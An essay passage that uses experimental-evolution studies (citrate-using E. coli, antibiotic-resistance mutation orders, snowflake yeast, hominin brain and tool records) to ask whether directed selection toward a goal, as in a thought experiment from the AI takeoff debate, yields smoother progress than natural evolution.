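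Other traits have responded similarly. Flour beetles selected for pupal weight kept getting heavier for 130 generations, and the yield of maize varieties in the United States has risen by about 1 per cent per year of introduction over seventy years. In all these cases, a gene variant contributes to the trait roughly independently of the other genes. Dawkins's program improved one letter at a time under the same condition.

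The breeder also needs a measure that picks up small differences. Weber used a wind tunnel to select fruit flies for flying speed over 100 generations, and *Multifaceted, Cross-Generational Costs of Hybridization in Sibling Drosophila species* describes a tunnel of the same type. The flies head upwind towards a light and the smell of yeast, through passages that connect 15 chambers. The headwind grows by 2 centimetres a second with each passage, and each fly stops in the last chamber it can reach. A tunnel with a single strong headwind would have rewarded only the flies that could already overcome it.

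### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

None of the maize lines gained an ability that maize had lacked. For new abilities, the closest real comparison between selecting for a goal and selecting for something else comes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before its sugar runs out. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

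The sugar is glucose, but the liquid also holds about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, another possible food. The citrate is there by historical accident. Later laboratories kept the concentration from a 1950 recipe for a procedure involving penicillin. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present, because the gene for the protein that carries citrate into the cell, *citT*, is switched off. Selection in these populations therefore favoured fast growth on glucose and did not target citrate use.

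After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one of the twelve populations gained a weak ability to use citrate. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces this to a duplicated stretch of DNA that placed a copy of the gene *citT* next to a switch that works in air. The protein it encodes exports a smaller molecule, succinate, for each citrate it brings in, so the cell loses much of what it gains. A further mutation switched on a second transporter, which recovers the succinate. By generation 33,000, some bacteria could use all the citrate in a day, and the population had grown several-fold.

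In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski tested whether the evolution of citrate use was a rare accident that could have happened at any time. They revived bacteria frozen at different dates and let them evolve again. A rare accident should have been equally likely whichever date they started from. As Leon, D'Alton and colleagues recount in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), citrate use seldom evolved again, even after months. It did so only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and more often in later samples. Blount and colleagues concluded that earlier mutations had prepared the population to evolve citrate use without giving it the ability. They suggested that history matters most for innovations "not easily evolved by gradual, cumulative selection" (quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, 2013).

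### Selecting for citrate use itself

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the delay came from the daily routine. In some flasks they gave *E. coli* only citrate to eat. In others they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then left the bacteria with only citrate for the rest of the week before moving 1 per cent of the culture to fresh liquid. The table shows the results of the weekly transfers. K-12 and B are two common laboratory strains, and Lenski's ancestor belongs to the B group.

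| Bacteria | Citrate concentration | Added food | Flasks that gained citrate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-12 | Four times Lenski's | Glucose | 9 of 9 |
| K-12, some lacking a stress gene | Four times Lenski's | Glycerol | 5 of 6 |
| K-12 | Same as Lenski's | Glucose or glycerol | 15 of 16 |
| B | Same as Lenski's | Glucose or glycerol | 4 of 12 |
| Lenski's ancestor | Same as Lenski's | Glucose or glycerol | 6 of 12 |

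Counting the flasks that had only citrate, the experiments yielded 46 independent mutants. The weak ability appeared after as few as 12 generations and the strong one within 100. The team sequenced four of the mutants and found the same kinds of change as in Lenski's population: extra copies of *citT*, then a rearrangement that connected the gene to a working switch, along with more activity from the second transporter. They concluded that citrate use was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the experiment's conditions.

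*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016) suggests that the first step towards growth on citrate might be a duplication of the whole citrate region, which is a common event. Dense cultures run low on oxygen, so the genes may be slightly active there, and a cell with more copies would get a little more citrate. More copies also give more chances for the rare rearrangement that switches *citT* on properly. But cells lose duplications in about 1 per cent of divisions, and the extra DNA slows their growth on glucose. In Lenski's routine, the bacteria spend only 16 to 18 hours a day without glucose before they have to compete on it again.

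At that rate of loss, about 6 per cent of the duplications would disappear during each day's 6.6 generations of growth. To spread, a mutant would have to gain enough from citrate each night to outweigh both that loss and the burden of carrying the extra DNA. With weekly transfers, the loss per transfer is the same, but the bacteria have roughly nine times as long to benefit from citrate.

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, in a post quoted in Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016). They accepted the experiments and the data, but pointed out that their own 2008 work had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks when they spread suitable bacteria on plates where citrate was the food. Citrate use had never been a goal of the long-term experiment, so its quick appearance under other conditions did not show that it could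 evolve easily under the conditions of that experiment. They also rejected the claim of Van Hofwegen and colleagues that no new genetic information had evolved. That claim had drawn the paper into the quarrel over intelligent design, but it has no bearing on how quickly or smoothly the ability arose.

### Why the reward made such a difference

Leon and colleagues then inserted an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from many points in the history of Lenski's population, and had each altered strain compete with an unaltered one under the usual daily routine. This directly measured how the active gene affected a strain's competitive success, which both sides had argued about only indirectly.

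| Bacteria from the main line | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early samples | +1.7% | 0.0 to +3.3% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2 to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3 to +2.0% |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% | +1.4 to +3.4% |

The first step towards citrate use probably helped slightly at the beginning. But the bacteria were still poorly adapted to Lenski's glucose liquid, and many other mutations brought larger gains. Descendants of a cell with one of those mutations would have crowded out the citrate users before a second mutation could improve them. By generation 10,000, adaptation to glucose had made the first step harmful, which created a valley of the kind Wright described. Later mutations removed the valley, and by then the competing improvements had become small enough for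 a gain of 2 per cent to survive.

None of this matters when citrate is the only food. Cells without the mutation can't grow at all, so the mutation helps whatever other genes a cell carries, and using glucose better gives rival cells no advantage. The same DNA change can therefore require an initial loss of fitness under one kind of selection and bring an immediate gain under another. This is good evidence for part of Ngo's suggestion, since selecting directly for the ability to use citrate opened a route that selection for growth on glucose had blocked for thousands of generations.

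Leon and colleagues' results do not refute the duplication theory, because they inserted a single stable copy of the gene, already connected to a working switch, and so did not test whether unstable extra copies come first. But the results do make it hard to attribute the delay to luck alone. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* likewise describes the ability as depending on the population's history, particularly an earlier adaptation to feeding on acetate, a waste product of the bacteria.

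Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, still maintain that no special history was needed. The B strain has a damaged gene that stops it from recovering succinate, so it needs a second, rare mutation that K-12 doesn't. They put the chance of getting *citT* working at about 1 in 10^5 and the chance of the repair at about 1 in 10^9, or 1 in 10^14 for both. That matches the roughly 10^14 cells that had lived by the time citrate use appeared, but a constant chance does not explain why only the later frozen samples succeeded. They also think all twelve populations would probably have gained citrate use rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12. That remains a prediction, because their own K-12 cultures were transferred weekly rather than daily.

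### Faster, but was it smoother?

Lenski's ancestral strain took 15 years to produce weak citrate users under daily transfers, but at most nine weeks under weekly transfers. The weekly schedule cut the time by a factor of nearly ninety and the number of generations by a factor of more than five hundred.

The ability to grow on citrate still appeared suddenly. In two flasks with only citrate, the trend over the first three weeks suggested that the bacteria would die out. In one, the number of living bacteria fell to about a tenth over 23 days and then began to grow exponentially. In the other, it fell almost a hundredfold and began to rise only after day 37.

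Part of this suddenness comes from counting all the bacteria together. The first flask began with about three billion cells, so it held about 300 million at its lowest point. If the recovery began with one mutant, its descendants would have needed about 22 doublings to make up 1 per cent of the living cells, and only six or seven more to outnumber the rest. On a logarithmic chart of citrate users alone, their growth would be a straight line, although the first one would still appear abruptly.

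The improvement from weak to strong citrate use is a better test because it can be measured by the share of the available citrate that the bacteria consume. In Lenski's population it took about 1,500 generations, or 5 per cent of the 33,000 that had passed. Under direct selection, the weak ability typically appeared after 12 to 30 generations and the strong one within 100. If a line reached them at generations 30 and 100, the improvement would take up 70 per cent of its history. Direct selection looks much smoother on this measure because, as in the earlier example with a threshold, it shortened the flat period before the improvement began. The improvement itself still came in a few large genetic steps.

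This comparison is rough because the strong mutants came from K-12, whereas Lenski's ancestor reached only the weak stage in the weekly transfers, and because starving bacteria divide so rarely that generations are a poor measure of time. Selection on citrate also doesn't guarantee steady improvement afterwards. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, kept citrate users on citrate alone for 2,500 generations. The bacteria adapted rapidly, but some populations appeared to decline in fitness.

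### The quantity that Lenski's experiment did select

Fitness was the target in the long-term experiment, and the laboratory measured it by having evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to fitness data from 50,000 generations. One curve levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law, in which the logarithm of fitness rises with the logarithm of time, so fitness grows more and more slowly but has no maximum. The power law fitted much better. Under such a law, if fitness rises by a tenth between generations 10,000 and 20,000, the next rise of a tenth takes until about generation 40,000.

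*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that fitness rose in steps early in the record, during roughly the first 2,000 generations, when single mutations had large effects. A mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent needs about 90 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. Measurements every 100 generations would show this as a step, with fitness flat before it and flat again until the next such mutation spreads. Measurements every 2,000 generations, the longest gap in the data Wiser and colleagues used, merge several steps into a slope.

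Later steps are harder to see at any resolution. A mutation that raises fitness by 2 per cent takes about 460 generations to spread in the same way, and several lineages with different useful mutations usually compete at once. Mutations also help less when the bacteria carrying them are already fit. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* notes that a simple model with this competition and these diminishing returns produces a power law, and that a power law fitted to only the earlier data predicts later fitness accurately. If smoothness means following the earlier trend, fitness in these populations was very smooth in the long run. Yeast seems to behave similarly. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes an earlier study in which yeast fitness rose predictably, at a slowing rate, for 4,000 generations.

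The first stage of citrate use fits Christiano's rule well, because the bacteria gained a new ability while their fitness rose by only 2.4 per cent. The second stage fits less well. Once the bacteria could use all the citrate, their numbers rose several-fold and their descendants took over most of the population. An untargeted ability can therefore matter little at first and later cause a jump in the target metric too.

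### Yeast selected to sink

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. Ratcliff and colleagues developed a procedure in which the experimenter lets a tube of yeast stand each day and breeds only from the cells that reach the bottom first. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* explains that this procedure selects directly on size, because larger objects sink faster.

The yeast responded by forming clusters, known as snowflake yeast, in as little as seven days. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces them to the loss of one gene, *ACE2*, which leaves each new cell attached to its mother. When a cluster grows too large, it breaks under strain, and the pieces grow into new clusters. One mutation was enough to produce a simple version of a many-celled body, which is usually considered one of the major innovations in the history of life.

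The same thing happened in another species. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes an experiment that applied the same treatment to ten populations of a dairy yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. The tubes stood for seven minutes a day, and only the bottom 6.7 per cent of the liquid went on to the next round. All ten populations evolved clusters within ten rounds, or about 70 generations.

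Snowflake yeast could then keep getting larger. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes yeast clusters that became 20,000 times larger than their ancestor after 400 to 600 rounds. That averages about 2 per cent a round, though the growth may have been uneven. Reaching this size required three physical changes. The cells packed less tightly, which reduced crowding. The bonds between mother and daughter cells became bigger and stronger. The branches became entangled, so a cluster could break only if many bonds gave way.

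Floc yeast, a different kind, evolved larger size much more easily under the same selection. Its clumps form from cells that stick together, so it can reach a visible size by becoming stickier. Whether direct selection for size produces gradual progress or requires a series of separate innovations can therefore depend on the starting organism as well as the target metric.

### How far away were these goals?

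In all these experiments, part of the goal was present at the start. Maize already contained oil and protein, *E. coli* already had a working citrate transporter that was switched off in air, and yeast only had to lose a gene. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed how much this matters by removing transporter genes before selection began. Among bacteria with both transporter genes and only citrate to eat, nearly all the mutants that could grow appeared within 40 days. Bacteria without the gene for the second transporter produced one such mutant, after 134 days, perhaps by activating a different transporter. Bacteria without *citT* never gained the ability. The reward was the same in every case, so selection was quick only when most of what the goal required had already evolved.

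Microbiologists can also search through far more mutations than animal breeders can. A useful mutation that occurs once in a billion cells should appear about three times in a flask of three billion. A breeder with 10,000 monkeys would wait about 100,000 generations for an equally rare mutation. She could avoid much of that wait if civilisation, like oil content in maize, depended on many genetic variants already present in the population.

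Her measurements would also be harder to make. An oil test gives a number for a single ear, and in a flask short of nutrients, selection acts on billions of cells without anyone having to examine them. Even when measurement is easy, selection improves what the test measures, which may not be what the breeder wanted. In the high-protein maize, most of the increase was in prolamins, alcohol-soluble proteins that contain little lysine, the amino acid whose shortage is the main nutritional weakness of maize protein.

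## How far do earlier steps fix the later path?

A breeder can change what she selects for at any time, but she can breed only from the animals that earlier selection has left her. The order of a search's earlier steps may therefore affect what it can reach next, which is called path dependence. This matters for smoothness because an early step may determine whether later progress is gradual or includes a large jump.

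Path dependence can arise in at least three ways. Some mutations help only when others are already present, so a population can't acquire them in just any order. A population may also get stuck on a local peak. And selection can eliminate inherited differences that are useless now but would be needed for a later step.

### Five mutations in 120 orders

Many bacteria resist penicillin by making beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The ordinary enzyme gives very little protection against a related drug, cefotaxime. Five mutations in the enzyme's gene together increase resistance to cefotaxime about 100,000-fold, according to *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006), although the measurements in the paper's table give about 47,000-fold.

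Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. To find out which orders natural selection could follow, the team built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into the same strain of *E. coli*, and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop the bacteria growing. They counted an order as one that selection could follow only if every mutation raised resistance when it occurred. Only 18 of the 120 orders met this condition.

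The other 102 fail because four of the five mutations have no effect, or a harmful one, in some combinations. One of these mutations, M182T, doesn't raise resistance on its own, but raises it 23-fold in bacteria that already have another mutation, G238S. G238S makes the enzyme break down cefotaxime faster, but also makes it less stable and more likely to clump. M182T helps these bacteria because it offsets those side effects.

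Resistance can rise at every step of an order but by very uneven amounts. The table gives three of the 18 open orders, calculated from the team's measurements. Resistance starts at 0.088.

| Order of mutations | Resistance after each one | Largest multiplication in one step | Largest step as a share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| G238S, E104K, A42G, M182T, g4205a | 1.4; 360; 2,100; 2,900; 4,100 | 257 times | 42% |
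| G238S, A42G, M182T, E104K, g4205a | 1.4; 23; 360; 2,900; 4,100 | 16 times | 62% |
| E104K, M182T, A42G, g4205a, G238S | 0.13; 0.18; 0.80; 1.4; 4,100 | 2,900 times | almost 100% |

The size of the largest jump in resistance depends heavily on when G238S arrives. This mutation multiplies resistance by about a thousand on average across the combinations of the other four mutations, but by only 16 if it comes first. In the eight open orders that begin with G238S, the largest single step multiplies resistance by between 16 and 257. The other ten begin with E104K, and each includes a step that multiplies resistance by at least 750. Christiano's argument about universality has the same form, since he expects a smaller jump if designers obtain the enabling ability before the abilities that depend on it.

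Suppose a selector always takes the mutation that raises resistance most. She starts with G238S, which avoids the 750-fold leaps, and then takes E104K for its 257-fold gain. Taking A42G second would have raised resistance only 16-fold, but it would have led to one of the two most even orders on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, her order is the more even one, because its largest step is 42 per cent of the total gain and no open order has a smaller largest step. So even with complete measurements, it isn't clear whether always taking the largest gain makes progress smoother or rougher.

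Selection probably makes the route more repeatable. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all populations would acquire the mutations in one of just four orders if every helpful mutation were equally likely to spread, and in one of two if mutations with larger gains spread more readily. They concluded that protein evolution might be largely reproducible.

A selector who requires a gain at every step also rules out many routes. By the team's figures, 76 of the 120 orders never lower resistance, but this selector would reject 58 of them because at least one step leaves resistance unchanged. A population could drift across such steps, as the programs in the Royal Road experiments did. Detours that add a mutation and later remove it might open more routes, and *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that they help in another protein.

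In this landscape, every combination of the five mutations except the best can gain resistance by adding at least one more of them, so a population can always keep climbing. Other landscapes can trap a population before it reaches the best combination. *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) points out that interactions that make a mutation helpful in one setting and harmful in another can have opposite effects on repeatability. They close some routes, which pushes populations onto those that remain, but they can also create several peaks, so populations may end up in different places.

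### Choosing the current leader

Suppose a breeder has two lines of animals and a test with a maximum score of 100. The first line gains 5 points a generation until it reaches a local peak at 50. The second gains 2 points a generation all the way to 100. After ten generations, the scores are 50 and 20, so she gives up the second line. The first line then stays at 50 unless several mutations happen to arrive together, in which case her best score leaps after a long pause. If she had kept both lines, her best score would have stayed at 50 for only 15 generations, then risen by 2 points a generation once the second line overtook the first.

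Something like this reversal happened in one of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria frozen at generation 500, when several lineages were competing. They compared two bacteria with the mutations that would later take over the population and two from lineages that would die out. All four were at least 13 per cent fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had persisted, the winners would have died out within about 350 generations.

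To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, the team started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and ran them for 883 generations. The first helpful mutations to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' descendants than in their rivals, but that gain alone would still have left the winners' descendants about 4.5 per cent behind. After several mutations, they finished about 2.1 per cent ahead on average, though not every one of them could beat every rival.

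The team traced part of the difference to a single gene, *topA*. Both groups had a helpful mutation in it, at neighbouring positions in the protein. A later mutation in a second gene, *spoT*, gave a large further benefit when combined with the winners' *topA* mutation, but little or none with the losers'. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in six of the 20 populations descended from the winners and in none of the 20 descended from the losers. Most of the winners' descendants improved without a *spoT* mutation, so other interactions between genes probably contributed too.

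A breeder who kept only the fittest bacteria at generation 500 would have discarded the line that later did better. In the flask, competition removed that weaker line slowly enough for it to recover. The breeder wouldn't have lost much, because the early leaders' descendants also kept improving and were only 2.1 per cent behind at the end. Choosing the current leader can therefore reduce later progress, but this experiment doesn't show it stopping progress completely.

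Present performance is still a good guide in many cases. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports that short-term fitness largely, though not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the long run. Biologists also find that fitter microbes tend to improve less from then on. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) call this the "rule of declining adaptability" in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*. The rule explains why less fit bacteria would catch up with fitter ones, but not why they would overtake them.

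Sánchez-Maroto and colleagues studied how strains of *E. coli* already resistant to one antibiotic adapted to related ones. The fitter strains acquired helpful mutations at a higher rate, but each mutation brought a smaller gain. Smaller, more frequent gains make progress smoother, so starting from the current best performer may give steadier improvement even where the final result is somewhat lower.

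### Losing and keeping variation

If the losing bacteria had died out, all their mutations would have been lost, because the *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks don't exchange genes. Animals that breed sexually can combine useful variants from different parents, but a breeder who uses few parents can still lose a variant by accident. Suppose 5 per cent of the copies of a gene in her population are a variant that makes language easier to learn but doesn't affect the trait she is currently selecting. If she breeds from ten animals, each with two copies of the gene, the chance that none of them carries the variant is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With a hundred parents, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

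If a breeder loses a variant, she has to wait for mutation to produce it again or bring in animals from elsewhere that carry it. A population that has lost many variants may respond quickly to selection at first and then stall, although the Illinois maize lines kept responding for a century without outside plants.

A breeder can also select for the ability to change. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two ways of living. In one lineage, a regulatory gene evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutates very easily. These mutations are reversible, so they let the bacteria adapt rapidly each time. Natural selection needed no foresight to favour the repeat, because lineages had to make the same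 change again and again.

Strong selection for one goal can also help with the next, provided it improves something that the next goal requires. In another experiment described in the review, researchers selected hard for yellow fluorescence in a protein and then began selecting for a new colour. The strong selection had produced proteins that folded and tolerated mutations better, and these reached the new colour sooner.

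### Goals that change along the way

In the Barnett experiment, the environment alternated between two states. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) simulated searches in which the goal itself changed. The most effective version used successive goals that differed but shared the same sub-goals. For their hardest logic-circuit goals, this cut the number of generations by a factor of about 95 (± 45) compared with a constant goal.

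A later paper by part of the same team gives an example in which circuits evolved to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the goal stayed constant, the circuits had ten logic gates and no separable parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND, the circuits had eleven gates in three parts, one for each XOR and one that combined the results. After a switch, evolution had to rewire only a few connections.

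*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) also reports that changing goals gave a larger speed-up on harder goals. The speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the time needed to reach a goal that stays constant. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when goals are constant, its speed-up is therefore about five times larger, and it takes only about twice as long when goals change.

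They explain the effect with a simpler system, which multiplies two inputs by adjustable weights a and b and adds the results. The first goal is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into 1, which requires a + b = 1. The second is to turn 1 and −1 into 1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both. Large weights slightly lower a design's score, so under the first goal alone the best design is a = b = ½. That design gives 0 instead of 1 on the second goal. Selection for one constant goal can therefore produce a design that is excellent at its task but poorly suited to a related one. When the goals alternate, the weights move to the values that satisfy both.

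Kashtan and colleagues suggested in the original paper that changing goals also help by pushing populations off local peaks. Evolution is faster under changing goals, but scores rise less steadily. A perfect circuit for the AND version gives the right answer for only eight of the 16 possible inputs when the goal switches to OR. If the score is the share of right answers, it falls by half at the switch and climbs back as evolution rewires the circuit. A breeder who kept changing her tests might reach civilisation sooner, but with less steady test scores.

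She would also need to know which sub-goals to keep, because random changes of goal rarely sped up the search and usually disrupted it. *Facilitated Variation* adds that simulated organisms with this kind of history adapt well to new goals only if the new goals are related to the old ones. In a broader test with 105 set-ups, *The variability of evolvability* found that changing environments had mixed effects on the highest fitness that populations reached. These results complicate Christiano's account of human evolution. Changing selection pressures may have made the record more abrupt, but some of these changes could also have prepared our ancestors for what came later.

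### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution depends so much on history that a second run would produce a different living world. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying "life's tape" a million times and wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that he described two different experiments. Sometimes the replay started from identical conditions, which tests the effect of chance mutations and accidents. Other times it started with a small change, which tests how far later events depend on earlier ones.

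Gould thought nobody could run either experiment, but biologists have since run both on a small scale. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies covering 17 species and found that repeatable outcomes are common. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells, and mutations spread in many of the same genes. But the exact mutations were rarely the same, and small differences in fitness persisted, which suggests the populations are climbing different fitness peaks. Only one of the twelve evolved citrate use, and the frozen samples showed that this depended on earlier mutations.

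Selection can also erase the effects of different histories. Another team took one bacterium from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved its descendants to maltose, a different sugar. These descendants differed widely in fitness at first, but after 1,000 generations on maltose they had become much more alike. Populations converge less when they have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

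The most useful pattern for Ngo's question is that populations with similar fitness in the conditions where they evolved often perform very differently in other conditions. Selection tends to make the targeted metric repeatable, while untargeted metrics depend more on each population's history. If Christiano is right, human evolution did not target technological ability for a long time, so a breeder who selected for it should get more consistent results from one run to the next. Every run might still include the same abrupt leap.

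Outside the laboratory, it is harder to measure how often evolution repeats itself. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores and again in two other groups of mammals. But woodpeckers reach grubs inside wood with a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses chisel-like teeth and a long finger. Blount and colleagues list hominins (the human line), elephants and the platypus among the kinds of animal that have evolved only once. They also note that we rarely know how many other lineages had the same opportunity, so we can't calculate a probability from either the repeated or the unique cases.

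Other work has not settled this question. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* finds many cases of repetition, and *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* says the question now is whether we can predict when evolution will repeat itself. However, *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reports much less repetition in proteins than Weinreich and colleagues expected. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns against relying on short experiments, because populations that quickly reach the same local peak may not find the highest one later.

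### When a jump is already locked in

Ngo proposed selecting monkeys, rather than chimpanzees, for civilisation. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he said that evolution might already have "locked in" a sharp discontinuity by the time it reached chimpanzees. If so, a breeder who started with chimpanzees would get a jump however carefully she selected.

This would happen in the earlier example where reflection makes the other four parts of a mind useful for culture. An animal with those four parts already in place goes from 0 to 4 points when it gains reflection, while an animal with only two of them goes from 0 to 2 and then gains the last two points one at a time. To make the chimpanzee's jump smaller, the breeder would first have to breed chimpanzees with worse memories or duller perception, and rewarding culture would not lead her to do that.

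In the antibiotic measurements, bacteria with every mutation except G238S have a resistance of 1.4, and the only remaining step multiplies it 2,900 times. Bacteria with none of the five mutations can reach the same end without any step that raises resistance more than 16-fold. Both groups face the same landscape and the same selection from then on, so the difference in smoothness comes entirely from where they start. Nobody knows whether chimpanzees are like the first group, with one very large step left. That depends on how much of their memory, perception and social skill would become useful for culture all at once, and monkeys have some of these abilities too.

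Directed selection is most likely to follow one gradual route repeatedly when many genes contribute independently, as they did for oil in maize, or when the enabling change is available early and already scores well. In either case, picking the current best does little harm. Directed selection is more likely to commit to a line that stalls when the landscape has several peaks, when the breeder keeps few parents, and when she selects so hard that a line 6 per cent behind disappears before its advantages show. She can reduce that risk by keeping several separate families, but if she has room for a hundred parents, ten families get only ten each, and each family loses rare variants faster than a single population of a hundred would.

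## Would monkeys selected for civilisation get there more smoothly than our ancestors?

In Ngo's thought experiment, a breeder starts with ordinary monkeys and, in each generation, breeds from those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as our ancestors' was. Shah expected more continuous progress if the breeder could reward signs of intelligence or culture along the way, and said he didn't know why Ngo leaned the other way.

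Ngo chose monkeys because a path that begins with chimpanzees might already be bound to include an abrupt rise. Nobody will run the experiment, but fossils, stone tools, animal studies and shorter breeding programmes each provide evidence about part of it. The human path comes first because it is the baseline for judging the monkeys' progress.

### How abrupt was the human path?

Brain volume in the human line rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, around three million years ago, to 1,350–1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Researchers disagree about the shape of the rise. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed the skulls of 285 individuals, repeating the analysis 1,000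 times with different plausible dates, body sizes and family trees. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, rather than in bursts when new species split off, and grew faster in later species. They call the overall pattern gradual but accelerating.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped specimens into 100,000-year periods and found two long pauses. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, paused until 700,000 and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago, so even the bursts of growth lasted hundreds of thousands of years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also rejects a smooth expansion. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Püschel and colleagues fitted a single trend to each species, which would average out a pause and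 a burst within that species.

Cotra asked Yudkowsky how fast brains should have grown if size was what mattered, and Gingerich's figures also allow a rough answer. He estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, much as traits do in living populations. If a standard deviation is a tenth of the average, a tripling is about 11 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, and steps of 0.15 in the same direction would cover it in about 75 generations. Our ancestors took roughly 120,000, so nearly all the steps must have cancelled out. Energy needs and difficult births may have held brains back, but the figures fit Cotra's suspicion that selection for intelligence was fairly weak on average.

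The stone tool record is more abrupt. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counts the steps needed to make tools of different ages. Scientific American quotes Paige comparing this to recipes, where more steps mean more complexity. The study compares these counts with those for tools made by living apes, by untrained people and by knocking flakes off stones at random. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) gives the ranges.

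| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The comparison tools took up to about six steps to make. Paige and Perreault therefore conclude that by at least 600,000 years ago our ancestors relied on cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned.

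If we had only the highest figure for each period, dated to the period's end, the record would show an enormous discontinuity. The maximum rose by one step in 1.2 million years, then by 11 steps in the next 600,000 years. At the earlier rate, those 11 steps would have taken about 13 million years.

That reading exaggerates the jump. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) estimated how fast the record for the longest sequence rose before and after a single change of pace, allowing for errors in dates and counts. The record rose 0.13 to 0.57 steps per 100,000 years before the change and 0.40 to 7.72 afterwards. These ranges overlap, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a rate about sixty times higher.

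Archaeologists have also found far fewer old sites than recent ones. Paige had 12 collections of tools from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from the much shorter period since. If one collection in twenty preserves a people's most elaborate technique, the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent with 12 collections and 90 per cent with 44. When Paige thinned out the recent collections to match the older ones, the change of pace could have come at almost any time in the past 3.39 million years, though most likely still in the last million.

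Bone and wood fill in some of the gap. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) lists systematic production of bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago and wooden structures by at least 400,000 years ago. It describes the changes between tool traditions as gradual and overlapping. Wood rarely survives that long, so the earliest wooden tools may be much older than the earliest ones found.

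Population rose later still. By rough estimates, there were 5 million people when farming began some 12,000 years ago, 250 million two thousand years ago and 8 billion today. The population doubled about every 1,800 years in the first interval and every 400 years in the second, even though our brains had stopped growing.

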